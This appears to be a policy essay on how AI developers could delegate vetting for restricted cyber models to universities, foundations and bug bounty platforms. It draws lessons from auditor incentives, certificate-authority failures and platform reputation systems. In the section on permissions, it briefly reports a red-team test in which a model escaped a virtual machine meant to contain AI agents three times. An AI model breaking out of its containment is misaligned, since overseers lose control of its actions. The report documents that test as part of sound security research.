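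Under the old arrangement, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's work under the two, so it did not come from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones. The plants also reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest reduced it most. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately, although other evidence suggested that paying auditors for accuracy helped.

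An intermediary that profits from the people it approves is in much the same position as an auditor paid by the plant it audits. A central fund could instead pay a fixed fee for each review, whatever the decision. The experiment also suggests that the threat of a severe penalty has little effect if nobody checks the work, since auditors already risked losing their certification before the experiment.

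Back-checks could greatly lower the required penalty. In the illustrative example, the university is penalized only if a researcher misuses the model and investigators trace it. Suppose instead that an outside team re-examines 20% of the university's files and can always tell when somebody skipped the interview or the calls to referees. A penalty of just over $1,000 per careless file, which even the small foundation could afford, would then make it worthwhile for the university to spend $200 on careful vetting, because it would have a one-in-five chance of paying the penalty if it didn't.

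However, back-checking a file would test much less than back-checking a chimney. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutant again, but nobody can measure whether a researcher will attack someone next year. An outside team can confirm only that the referee exists and that somebody called, not that the referee was right. Waiting for the outcome would not help much either. If a careless university sponsors 100 people at the rates in the example, there is about a 78% chance that investigators will trace no misuse to any of them, and the university will look as good as a careful one.

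Random assignment also conflicts with a main reason for using intermediaries, which is that they know the people concerned. A stranger would be more impartial than the researcher's own department but would know less about her. Her supervisor could supply the evidence, and a randomly chosen reviewer from another university could make the decision. That would keep some of the local knowledge but add work and delay.

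Gujarat's regulator also had real power over the plants, about a tenth of which had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the experiment. A developer can close accounts, but it has no such power over an attacker who already has a working exploit. Unlike the auditors, who were too lenient, an intermediary that fears a penalty may be too strict, so outside checkers would need to review refusals as well as approvals.

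### Comparing the sanctions

Suspending the person who misused the model is the quickest sanction, and it falls on the right individual. It should come first in almost every case, but by itself it gives the intermediary no reason to vet the next applicant more carefully.

A developer can put pressure on the intermediary by capping the number of people it may sponsor. A new intermediary might start with ten places and earn more as its files pass inspection, which also limits the damage while the developer learns how reliable it is. Full suspension is harsher, but it has precedents. Browser makers have removed failed certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, and Linux kernel maintainers once banned contributions from the University of Minnesota. But if one of a university's 200 researchers misuses the model, suspending the university also punishes the other 199. The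 developer may therefore hesitate, and a large intermediary may come to count on that. The threat also has little effect on an institution that gained little from the scheme.

A bond addresses the risk that an intermediary cannot pay. The institution deposits money in advance and forfeits it if investigators trace misuse to one of its researchers. A single bond of $133,000 could cover 100 researchers in the example, because even a careless university would have only about a 3% chance of two or more traced cases. At 5% interest, tying up that money would cost about $67 a year for each researcher. A large university could afford this, but a volunteer foundation would need a donor or the developer to provide the deposit. If the donor stands to lose the money, the foundation has less reason to be careful.

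Insurance is better at compensating victims, but it can weaken the incentive to vet. If an insurer pays everything above the first $10,000, careful vetting saves the university only $15 per researcher. The incentive returns if the insurer can identify careless universities and charges them more. With a penalty of $133,000, the expected cost per researcher is about $133 for a careful university and $333 for a careless one. A premium that reflected this difference would save the careful university $200 per researcher, exactly what the vetting costs. But insurers would need a way to inspect the vetting, and they have no claims history from schemes like this to base premiums on.

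For most intermediaries, modest penalties for carelessly kept files and a cap that depends on inspections look more practical than one very large penalty after an attack. Full suspension would be reserved for an intermediary that hid misuse or falsified its records. Victims would still need compensation, which a small intermediary could provide only through insurance or with the developer's help.

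### Strict liability and well-known names

Under strict liability, an intermediary pays for any traced misuse, however careful it was. The objection is that it will then admit only safe, well-known people. Suppose, again for illustration, that a university gains $400 from each researcher it sponsors, spends $200 on vetting, and pays a $133,000 penalty for each traced misuse, with half of all misuse traced. After careful vetting, an established researcher still has a 1 in 2,000 chance of misusing the model, which adds about $33 in expected penalties. A newcomer the university can find out less about has a 1 in 200 chance, which adds about $333. On average, the university comes out $167 ahead by sponsoring the established researcher and $133 behind by sponsoring the newcomer, even though 199 out of 200 such newcomers would do no harm.

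Some banks have reacted to penalties for handling laundered money by leaving Caribbean countries. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeepers will also raise their prices to cover their liability, and that this may drive away only law-abiding clients. A $500 sponsorship fee might deter a volunteer who wants to fix a software library for free, but it would not deter a criminal who expects a large ransom. The legal scholar Lawrence Cunningham warns that liability also makes gatekeepers less willing to do the job at all, and suggests adding rewards for doing it well.

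A fault-based rule, under which the intermediary pays only if it vetted carelessly, resolves much of the objection. The university can then gain from sponsoring either researcher at a cost of $200. The penalty can also be smaller, because a careless university would be liable for all traced misuse by its researchers, including misuse that careful vetting would not have prevented. In the original example, about $80,000 would be enough.

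But somebody has to define careful vetting. If the definition requires a degree, an employer and two academic referees, it will exclude the unaffiliated just as strict liability would. A better standard would allow other evidence of skill and good conduct, such as a supervised trial on a deliberately vulnerable program. Strict liability does have the advantage of giving the university a reason to act on warning signs that no written standard mentions. A developer could keep some of that benefit by requiring intermediaries to report such signs promptly. It could also apply Cunningham's idea by paying more for reviews of people without the usual credentials, whether or not the reviewer approves them.

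## Delegated trust and the record of certificate authorities

A developer that admits a researcher because her university vouches for her is relying on delegated trust. Web browsers have relied on it since the 1990s, accepting websites that the browser makers know nothing about because organisations called certificate authorities vouch for them. Some of these authorities have failed badly, and investigators and browser makers have published detailed accounts of what went wrong.

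### How a browser comes to trust a website

Suppose a customer opens her bank's website. The browser can show it without a warning because of four steps, most of which took place long before her visit:

1. The browser's maker chose which authorities to trust and put their root certificates in a list called the root store. Each root certificate contains a public key. The authority keeps the matching private key secret and signs other certificates with it. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can make one.
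2. The bank asked one of these authorities for a certificate. The authority checked that the bank controlled its web address, for instance by asking it to put a random code on the site.
3. The authority signed a certificate linking the bank's address to the bank's own public key until an expiry date. Authorities usually sign with the key of an intermediate certificate, which they have signed with the root key, so that they can keep the root key locked away.
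4. When the customer connects, the bank's server sends both certificates and proves that it holds the bank's private key. The browser checks the address, dates and signatures, and follows the signatures up to a root in its store.

The weakness is that the browser will accept a certificate for the bank from any authority in the store. According to ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust*, an authority without technical restrictions can issue a certificate for almost any web address. An attacker who takes over an obscure authority can therefore impersonate the bank to anyone whose connection they can intercept. The bank cannot protect itself by choosing a careful authority, and ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* observed that websites have little incentive to choose one.

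ENISA counted about 600 trusted authorities in 2011. If each of n authorities has an independent chance p of a serious failure in a given year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 600 authorities and an illustrative p of 0.5%, this chance is about 95%. A developer with 50 equally reliable intermediaries would still face a 22% chance of at least one serious failure each year.

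### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that also issued certificates for government services. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructs the intrusion. The intruder reached DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, entered the protected network on 1 July and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July, revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and hired a security firm, but did not tell the public. By the end of the month, it believed it had contained the problem.

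DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered every Google subdomain. DShield's *DigiNotar audit* shows that this certificate was in use from 4 August. Somebody used it to impersonate Google to roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, and probably read their traffic. The breach came to light when a user in Iran got a warning while logging in to Gmail and posted about it on a forum, according to Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 41 days after detecting the intrusion, and the Dutch government learned of the breach the same day.

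Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on servers the intruder controlled. Nobody could tell all the good certificates from the bad, so browser makers removed DigiNotar's root entirely. The removal disrupted many Dutch websites, and the company went bankrupt. The Iranian users, who had never chosen DigiNotar, suffered the worst harm.

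### Symantec and Entrust

Symantec was a much larger authority, with brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates* (Böck, 2017) reports that in January 2017 Symantec was found to have issued certificates for domains whose owners had not requested them. After a two-month investigation, Google's Chrome team concluded that Symantec had misissued at least 30,000 certificates. That figure counts certificates issued without proper checks, not known attacks. *Google to Distrust Symantec Issued Certificates Amid Misuse* (CircleID, 2017) also reports that Symantec strongly objected.

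Part of the trouble was that Symantec had delegated its role further. gHacks' *Google: timeline for distrusting all Symantec Certificates in Chrome* quotes Google as saying that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without the necessary oversight. Browser users were therefore relying on Symantec's judgement of these partners as well as on Symantec itself.

Google first proposed to reduce the maximum age of Symantec certificates with each version of Chrome. Fordham University's *Google slaps Symantec for sloppy certs, slow show of SNAFUs* (2017) sets out the schedule, which started at 33 months and ended at nine. Under the final plan, Chrome 66 rejected certificates issued before June 2016, and Chrome 70 rejected the rest later in 2018, more than a year and a half after the January discovery. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned website operators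 that their sites would break if they did not replace the affected certificates. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority.

Entrust lost its place as a certificate authority trusted by Chrome without any known attack. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) described persistent problems going back to 2020, many of which outsiders could follow in public incident reports. Hours after it appeared, on 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2024) originally said blocking would start on 1 November, but Google later moved the date to 12 November. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, so operators could switch at their next renewal.

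Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. That may have been true of each incident, but a browser maker also has to judge whether an authority will respond well to the next one. Sectigo, a competitor, acquired Entrust's public certificate business in early 2025.

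### The removals of 2025 and 2026

Google used the same gradual method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates* reports that Chrome would reject only certificates they issued after 31 July 2025. In July 2026, Google told the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that certificates under its root broke a newer Chrome rule. According to its incident report on Mozilla's tracker (Mozilla, 2026), Firmaprofesional had until 30 September before Chrome would reject new certificates, and it requested removal instead of an exemption.

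A much more serious failure came to light in October. Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026) reports that eMudhra, an Indian authority, generated a batch of private keys on 30 April 2025. Each should have been a random number more than 100 digits long, but a faulty script produced keys smaller than 256, one of which was 4. Staff mistakenly used these keys for eight intermediate certificates. Anyone could have found such a key by trying at most 256 numbers, then forged a certificate for any website.

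A researcher known as Wayne discovered the weak keys on 17 October 2026 while checking a public database. Chrome and Firefox blocked the eight certificates later that day, eMudhra revoked them on the 18th, Apple blocked them on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th. By then the flaw had been public for almost 18 months. It is unknown whether anyone exploited it in that time.

Google and Mozilla then removed the root behind the weak certificates, and eMudhra estimated that its customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that eMudhra withdrew an assurance that other keys were safe and revoked eight more intermediates. Microsoft announced that it would remove all ten remaining eMudhra roots, while Google and Mozilla let older certificates run until they expired.

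eMudhra is leaving the public website certificate business, which brought in only about 1% of its revenue according to Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust*. Its customers had more urgent work to do than it had revenue to lose.

### Which repairs depend on the authority's good will

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules, called baseline requirements, through an association called the CA/Browser Forum. These rules let outsiders show that an authority has broken its obligations before anyone is harmed. They also have gaps. For example, eMudhra pointed out that the rules did not require it to compare the key it certified with the key it had originally generated.

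Strict rules can seriously burden customers who did nothing wrong. In July 2026 HARICA, an authority that serves European universities, found that it had issued certificates in breach of its own policy, and the rules required it to revoke them within five days. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told administrators to renew their certificates immediately, including those who had just renewed because of an earlier HARICA error.

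Outside audits did not prevent some of the worst failures at certificate authorities. An independent auditor checked DigiNotar every year, yet investigators found weak administrator passwords and no antivirus protection. eMudhra passed two audit cycles while its keys were guessable, and an outsider recovered those keys from public certificates in less than a second. Like the surprise re-measurements in Gujarat, this shows the value of testing results instead of only reviewing written procedures.

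Revocation also depends on the authority, which normally has to declare its own certificate invalid. DigiNotar failed to revoke a certificate it had overlooked. Microsoft's authority missed the five-day deadline for revocation, and a commenter in Mozilla's *Microsoft PKI Services* asked how it could expect to remain trusted after what had happened to Entrust. Browser makers now send users their own block lists, which don't require the authority's help. But iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* found that curl, a common download tool, still accepted the compromised eMudhra certificates on Apple computers after Apple blocked them.

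Certificate Transparency requires much less good will. HTTP Toolkit's *Android Chrome 99 expands Certificate Transparency, breaking all MitM dev tools* describes how it works. An authority sends each new certificate to an independent public log, which returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. Browsers that enforce Certificate Transparency reject certificates without a receipt. The log calculates a fingerprint of every entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. If the operator later changed or deleted an entry, that fingerprint would no longer match.

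An authority that wants its certificates to work in such a browser must therefore make them public. If browsers had required this in 2011, DigiNotar's intruder could not have used the Google certificate against them without leaving a public record. Browsers can also enforce gradual distrust by relying on the log's timestamp for a certificate, which the authority cannot backdate.

Public logs expose improperly issued certificates only if someone reads the logs. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had mistyped addresses during internal tests. According to Red Hot Cyber, the first of these certificates dated from February 2024, and Fina had published them in the logs as usual. Nobody reported them on Mozilla's mailing list until 3 September 2025, about 19 months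 later.

Expiry ends trust in a bad certificate even if nobody notices the problem. The CA/Browser Forum has voted to cut the maximum life of a website certificate in stages to 47 days by 2029, so a bad one will stop working within weeks. According to *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, Mozilla also stops trusting an authority's root certificate for websites once its key is more than 15 years old.

### Rules for intermediaries

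Certificate authorities could vouch for almost any address, but an intermediary doesn't need such broad power. A university could vouch only for its staff, students and close collaborators, and a foundation only for maintainers of its projects. The developer's system should enforce these limits by rejecting anyone outside the agreed group. Given Symantec's experience, it should also reject people admitted through a sub-partner the developer has never approved. If 50 intermediaries could each admit only 20 people, a failure at one would put 20 places at risk instead of 1,000.

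A sanction can be limited to the subordinate at fault. In 2011 Entrust told Mozilla that one of its subordinates, a Malaysian company called DigiCert Sdn. Bhd., had issued 22 certificates with weak keys. Mozilla withdrew trust from the subordinate but not from Entrust (*Revoking Trust in DigiCert Sdn. Bhd Intermediate Certificate Authority*, 2011). If a university reports that one of its departments has been careless, a developer could likewise suspend that department's admissions to the tool without affecting the rest of the university.

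Each admission should also go into a log that neither the intermediary nor the developer controls. The developer would open an account only after receiving a receipt from the log, so an intermediary could not admit people secretly. If an intruder took over the university's systems, as one took over DigiNotar's, investigators would still have a complete list of admissions.

A fully public log would be dangerous, though. A criminal who wanted a restricted model could look up who had access and try to steal their passwords, and some governments might pressure researchers named in the log. The log's operator could instead publish the number of people each intermediary has admitted and a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry, and show names only to inspectors. The operator would have to add a long random number to each entry before computing its fingerprint, because otherwise anyone could compute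 fingerprints of well-known researchers' names and look for matches. A researcher who was given the number for her own entry could still find it and check it.

Secrecy means fewer people can spot mistakes. Wayne found eMudhra's weak keys because the data was open to him. A partly secret log would therefore need inspectors who are paid to read it. The log should also email the researcher at an address the developer has confirmed separately, so she learns if somebody has gained access in her name.

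Both the researcher's admission and the intermediary's own approval should expire. A 47-day period suits websites because software can renew a certificate automatically, but people take longer to check. At the illustrative $200 per check used earlier, vetting 200 researchers would cost $40,000 a year if done annually and about $310,000 a year if done every 47 days. It would be more practical to do a full check every year and a quick automatic one each month to confirm that the researcher still works or studies at the institution.

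Removal should depend on whether the developer can distinguish the good admissions from the bad:

- If an intermediary has been slow or careless but its records are reliable, the developer can stop new admissions and let current ones run until they expire, as Google did with Entrust.
- If the problem affects a known group of accounts, the developer can close those immediately and keep the others open.
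- If the records are unreliable or an attacker controls the intermediary, the developer has to suspend everyone, as browser makers did with DigiNotar, and then re-admit people one at a time.

In the last case, honest researchers need a quick way to regain access. The developer could keep a copy of the evidence behind each admission, such as the referees' names and the results of a skills test, so that another institution would not have to start again. It could also give priority to researchers with a clean history. Website operators have generally had to find a new authority themselves, but they had many to choose from, whereas a researcher might have no other institution to turn to.

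### Where the comparison breaks down

A certificate authority can automatically check whether an applicant controls a web address by asking for a code to appear on the site, but no automated check can establish whether a researcher has good intentions. Ordinary web certificates don't involve any check of intentions, so a swindler who sets up a fake shop can get a valid certificate for its address.

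This also affects how people discover mistakes. Cloudflare could say with certainty that it had not asked Fina for certificates. A log can expose a forged admission, but if a university admits a student who later attacks a hospital, the log will correctly record the admission without showing that it was unwise. The methods that worked for the web are therefore best suited to the factual parts of vouching, such as the researcher's identity, her job and whether the institution approved her. Assessing her competence and purpose still requires human judgement, with its incentive problems.

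A developer can withdraw trust faster than a browser maker can. Copies of a root store sit on billions of devices, some of which rarely get updates, so a bad certificate can remain trusted long after browser makers have removed it. A restricted cyber model runs on servers that the developer or its partners control, so once the developer closes an account, the user's next request fails, though the user keeps any exploits already saved.

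### Could an intermediary become too important to remove?

In March 2011, a few months before DigiNotar's failure became public, an attacker obtained rogue certificates through Comodo, which had about a quarter of the global market. ENISA warned that withdrawing trust from such a large authority would have serious global consequences, and that such authorities were arguably too large to fail. Symantec's case shows that size can delay removal without preventing it. Google took more than a year and a half over the whole process, compared with about four and a half months from the announcement to the cut-off for Entrust. The comparison is rough, because Symantec's old certificates stopped working while Entrust's did not, and the Symantec plan had to give a new operator time to take over.

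Suspending an intermediary for restricted models would harm fewer third parties than rejecting a certificate authority. If browsers suddenly rejected a large authority, people worldwide might be unable to reach the websites of shops, hospitals and government offices. If a developer suspended a large bug bounty platform, the platform's researchers would lose a tool, and some flaws would stay unfixed for longer. That harm is real, but it would be easier to tolerate for a few weeks while the developer arranged an alternative.

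On the other hand, a self-taught researcher whom one foundation has known for six years cannot replace that relationship as quickly as a website can get a new certificate from another authority, which takes minutes. The fairness of removing an intermediary therefore depends more on how many people would have no alternative than on the total number it serves. A foundation that sponsors only 50 such researchers might be harder to remove fairly than a platform with 2,000 users who also have employers or published records.

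A developer can reduce this dependence before an intermediary fails. It could cap the share of admissions that come through any one intermediary, and ask each researcher to name a second institution willing to confirm at least her identity and past work. If the first institution failed, she could keep a lower level of access while the second completed its checks. Some researchers will not have a second institution, and the developer would have to review them itself or be prepared to cut them off for their intermediary's failure.

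## Identity, reputation and permission on bug bounty platforms

Bug bounty platforms already establish many of the facts needed to vouch for a security researcher. They check identity documents, score each researcher's reports and record which systems a researcher may test. An AI developer could ask a platform about a researcher's identity, reputation and permissions, but could not infer any one of these from the other two.

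### One hospital, three researchers

Suppose a hospital runs a bounty programme that covers its appointment website but not the server holding patient records. Three people on the platform ask a restricted cyber model for an exploit:

- Anna has passed an identity check and has an excellent record. She has found a link from the appointment site to the records server and wants to attack the server. The platform knows who she is and how well she works, but she doesn't have permission.
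- Ben wants to test only the appointment site, from an account with an excellent record. He bought the account from its owner last week. The record is real and the site is in scope, but the platform doesn't know who he is.
- Chloe showed her passport yesterday and also wants to test the appointment site. She has never sent in a report, so nobody knows whether she can test it without taking it offline.

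If the platform told the developer only that all three accounts were in good standing, the developer could not tell these cases apart. The developer would need separate answers on identity, record and permission.

### Identity and background checks

HackerOne, an American platform, requires everyone to pass an identity check before reporting to a bounty programme. HackerOne's *ID Verification* explains that researchers photograph a physical passport, identity card or similar document through Veriff, an outside company, and may also have to take a selfie. Each person can verify only one profile and must renew the check every year. HackerOne permanently bans anyone who submits a forged document or gets somebody else to do the check. It doesn't require the check for vulnerability disclosure programmes, which let outsiders report flaws but don't necessarily pay them.

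Bugcrowd, another large platform, introduced a similar rule in May 2026 for the bounty programmes it manages. It had seen people open new accounts to get round bans or to spread out large numbers of poor reports, and it wants every submission to be "attributable to a responsible individual". Verifying identity makes a ban harder to evade, but Bugcrowd designed its check to happen only once, so the check doesn't show who is using the account months later. Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity* confirms that people who have already passed a check, for instance to receive payments, don't need to repeat it. Ben might therefore go unnoticed there for a long time.

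These checks also exclude some honest people. HackerOne makes no exceptions for anyone whose document Veriff doesn't support, and researchers under 18 have to ask HackerOne's support staff about alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic already check identities, so a platform's check would mostly save researchers from proving their identity twice.

HackerOne Clear, a tier for programmes that often give researchers internal access or login credentials, adds a criminal background check. HackerOne orders the fullest check that each country's law allows, so how thoroughly badge holders are checked can vary by country. For Americans, the check covers address history, criminal records, the sex offender registry and a US Treasury watchlist. Researchers cannot join from 14 countries and territories where such checks are illegal, including Israel, Hong Kong and Jersey.

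Synack is more selective. It also pays outside researchers for the flaws they find, though it says it isn't a bug bounty programme. Synack reviews an applicant's résumé, tests their technical skills, checks their identity and background, interviews them about their behaviour and then trains them. It has historically accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Intigriti, a European platform, says each customer decides whether to work only with researchers who have passed an identity check.

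HackerOne co-founder Jobert Abma told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that light vetting can be enough because most of the systems researchers test are on the public internet, where anyone can already attack them. This argument is weaker for a restricted cyber model, since approval would give a researcher a capability that most attackers lack. Clear and Synack are therefore better precedents than an ordinary public bounty programme.

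Perhaps few researchers have gone through checks this strict. *The 2020 Hacker Report* (2020) put HackerOne's membership at more than 600,000 registered hackers, who had submitted just over 150,000 valid vulnerabilities. That is about one for every four accounts, so many members had probably never found one. Intigriti claims more than 125,000 researchers, and YesWeHack, a French platform, reported over 35,000 in *Demand for crowdsourced security booms* (2022). None of these totals shows how many people are active or have passed an identity check.

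### Reputation scores and private programmes

HackerOne starts every researcher with 100 points of reputation and adjusts the total as organisations close reports. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a researcher gains 7 points for a valid report, loses 5 for an inapplicable one and loses 10 for spam. Each bounty adds another 10 to 50 points, depending on how it compares with the programme's usual payments. If a researcher's total falls, HackerOne limits how many reports they can send.

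A large point total may only mean that a researcher has sent a lot of reports, so HackerOne also calculates two averages. Signal is the average number of points per report, on a scale from −10 to 7, and Impact is the average per bounty, from 0 to 50. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* compares two researchers who both have 141 points. Alice's Signal is 4.6 and Bob's is 2.09, which indicates that her reports are more consistently valid.

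If a share v of a researcher's reports are valid and the rest are inapplicable, then

Signal = 7v − 5(1 − v) = 12v − 5.

HackerOne's *Background Checks* sets a minimum Signal of 4 for Clear, so at least 75% of a qualifying researcher's reports would have to be valid. Clear also requires an Impact of 15 and $15,000 in lifetime bounties. Impact is harder to interpret because a $1,000 bounty from a programme that normally pays $300 can earn more points than a $5,000 bounty from one that normally pays $8,000.

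HackerOne also uses these scores to fill private programmes. According to HackerOne's *Invitations*, researchers need an established reputation, a Signal of at least zero and no violations of the code of conduct to be invited. HackerOne sends more invitations when a programme has received too few reports and stops when it has enough, so a researcher who meets the requirements may still not be invited. Asking a private programme for an invitation breaks the rules. YesWeHack's *Crowdsourced Cybersecurity, Built for Enterprise-Grade Protection* describes a similar service, in which the platform picks high-ranking researchers with suitable skills for its customers.

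Researchers on HackerOne must not discuss their private programmes, so some of their best work leaves no public record. An AI developer that looks for published credits would miss it. HackerOne could confirm, without naming its customers, that a researcher had reported 20 serious flaws in the past two years. That information is a much better reason to consult a platform than its copy of the researcher's passport.

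Newcomers have the opposite problem, because HackerOne doesn't calculate Signal until a researcher has more than three closed reports. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, received more than 30 reports in about a month over the winter of 2025–26, many of them poor. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* set a minimum Signal of 1.0, which by the same formula means that half of a researcher's reports must be valid. In February 2026 the project also stopped taking HackerOne reports from people with no Signal, who now have to contact its security team on Slack.

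A good score is also weak evidence of good intentions, because it covers only the flaws a researcher chooses to report. Somebody who finds ten, reports nine and sells the tenth to a criminal could have a perfect Signal. Platforms can punish misconduct, but only after someone notices it. Under HackerOne's *Clear Rules of Engagement*, the company investigates complaints, speaks to those involved and may impose a temporary or permanent ban, depending on severity and apparent intent.

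In a Bugcrowd (2026) survey of more than 2,000 people, 82% of hackers said they used AI, so a reputation score increasingly reflects a researcher's tools as well as their ability. If only some researchers have access to a restricted model, their scores will probably rise faster. A developer that then chose new users by score would favour people who already had access.

### Permission, and how a platform could pass it on

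Only a system's owner can give permission to test it, and the platform publishes the terms. For example, YesWeHack runs a programme for its own site that prohibits tests likely to interrupt the service and excludes the wallet and identity-checking features, which other companies provide. Platforms also offer standard legal terms. HackerOne has promoted a safe harbour for good-faith security research since 2022 and has since added one for people who test AI systems (HackerOne, 2026).

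Permission is especially hard for a developer to check, and a platform could help a good deal. When the hospital admits a researcher, the platform could send the developer the list of web addresses in scope and the date permission ends. The model's safeguards could then treat an exploit for the appointment site differently from one for the records server. Anna's request would fail even though she is a verified researcher with an excellent score.

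The platform could also enforce the limits itself by hosting the model in an environment that could reach the internet only through the platform's gateway. Parts of this already exist. YesWeHack's *Trust and Security* describes a private network that makes researchers' traffic come from one fixed address, which a customer can monitor. Some Clear programmes require researchers to use HackerOne's gateway or label their traffic. These tools mainly make testing visible to the customer, so the platform would also have to block everything out of scope. It would need strong isolation too. Trail of Bits, an American security firm, asked GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to break out of a virtual machine used to contain AI agents, and the model succeeded three times.

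Permission to test a system doesn't always include permission to test it with AI. YesWeHack tells researchers in its programme not to use automated tools. Researchers in the Clear programme must keep vulnerability and customer information confidential, and pasting it into a model whose developer stores the prompts could breach that confidentiality. A platform would therefore have to ask each customer whether researchers may use a restricted model, and on what terms.

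The researcher with the flaw in the compression library would gain little from this. She is testing her own copy of open-source software, so she doesn't need an owner's permission. If she has never worked for bounties, the platform also has no record of her. Platforms can vouch much better for people who test companies' live websites.

### Restricted models on the platforms today

HackerOne has access to restricted models from both developers. It joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing in July 2026. Salivio (2026), in *HackerOne joins Anthropic cyber defence AI programme*, reported that it would use Mythos 5 only on its own systems and products, not on customers' programmes. On its first run, the model found a critical flaw that could have let an attacker run code on HackerOne's servers, although the company's deployment of the software prevented this. Three code changes, each safe on its own,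 had together created the flaw. HackerOne fixed it within 48 hours. However, a few weeks of scanning produced hundreds of findings, and HackerOne's chief product officer, Nidhi Aggarwal, warned that checking them can become a bottleneck.

In September, HackerOne (2026) announced that its products H1 Code Security Audit, H1 Code and H1 Remediation could use OpenAI's cyber models. Customers choose whether to turn the models on, and they receive findings with a plan for fixing each one. In the announcement, HackerOne described human researchers as a complementary layer of security but did not offer them the models.

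HackerOne also takes part in Patch the Planet, which OpenAI funds and launched with Trail of Bits in June to help open-source projects. Engineers at Trail of Bits use restricted models such as GPT‑5.5‑Cyber to look for flaws, check each finding by hand and write patches with the maintainers. HackerOne provides the shared system for receiving, sorting and tracking reports (Sherrets and Singh, *Patch the Planet*). Participating projects get ChatGPT Pro and API credits, and some may get Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning tool (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026). The specialised cyber models stay with the security engineers, who run them on the projects' behalf.

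In its first week, the programme covered 19 projects and maintainers accepted 37 patches, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet*. By early November, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases. It had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted patches for 472, or 23% of the issues reported. Two thirds of the issues still had no patch, which suggests that engineers' time now limits the work more than access to a model does.

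There is no public sign that individual researchers can get access to a restricted cyber model through HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti, YesWeHack or Synack. HackerOne's arrangements serve its own systems, paying customers and selected open-source projects. OpenAI's partner programme also limits direct access to the approved partner, so a platform would need different terms to sponsor researchers. Bounty hunters who want access to a model still have to apply to the developer individually.

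### Who pays the platform

Organisations that want their systems tested pay the platforms. Synack charges them a flat fee and pays researchers according to what they find. Intigriti sells subscriptions and takes no commission on bounties, which it says keeps its advice neutral between customers and researchers. A platform that lets in a dishonest researcher may lose the customer whose system the researcher damages, so its incentives are better than those of the Gujarat auditors, who depended on the plants they inspected.

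But a researcher could also use a restricted model to attack a company that isn't the platform's customer, and that company has no subscription to cancel. An honest researcher has little commercial leverage either. If a platform refused to vouch for her, it would lose her future reports but no subscription revenue, which makes it more tempting to turn away unusual applicants.

Platforms now also sell automated testing. HackerOne offers AI agents alongside human testers, and Bugcrowd advertises Savant Pathseeker for automated penetration testing. A platform that has a strong model for its own products has a commercial reason not to share it with researchers who compete with those products. But platforms also sell the researchers' work, so they would benefit if the researchers found more vulnerabilities. A developer could require a platform to sponsor outside researchers as a condition of getting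 the model for its own use.

Researchers also have reason to be cautious because their confidential reports would be valuable for training a competing AI system. HackerOne says it does not train generative models on these reports or on customers' vulnerability data, or allow others to do so. Bugcrowd complains that some people submit reports to train their own AI systems on the platform's feedback.

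### Machine-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

AI has made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. HackerOne reported that submissions had grown 76% in a year and reached a record in March 2026, while the share confirmed as exploitable stayed at about 25%. For every 100 reports a year earlier, there were now 176. The number confirmed as exploitable rose from about 25 to 44, but the number of other reports that somebody had to read also rose, from about 75 to 132.

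Some projects fared much worse. Volunteers maintain much of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. In January 2026, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would end its bounty programme on HackerOne at the end of the month. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. Stenberg said the share of reports that proved correct fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. He hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to submit careless reports.

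curl moved its security reports to GitHub, a site where developers share code, but Stenberg soon called the move a mistake. The project returned to HackerOne in March without restoring the bounty. The platform's tools for handling reports were evidently worth having even though paying for reports had become harmful.

Identity checks might have only partly helped the curl project, since people can submit nonsense under their real names. Bugcrowd therefore supplements identity checks by banning accounts that mass-produce submissions or send ten or more invalid reports, and by limiting how many unresolved reports a poorly performing account can have at once. These rules protect the people who sort reports, but they give newcomers less room for mistakes.

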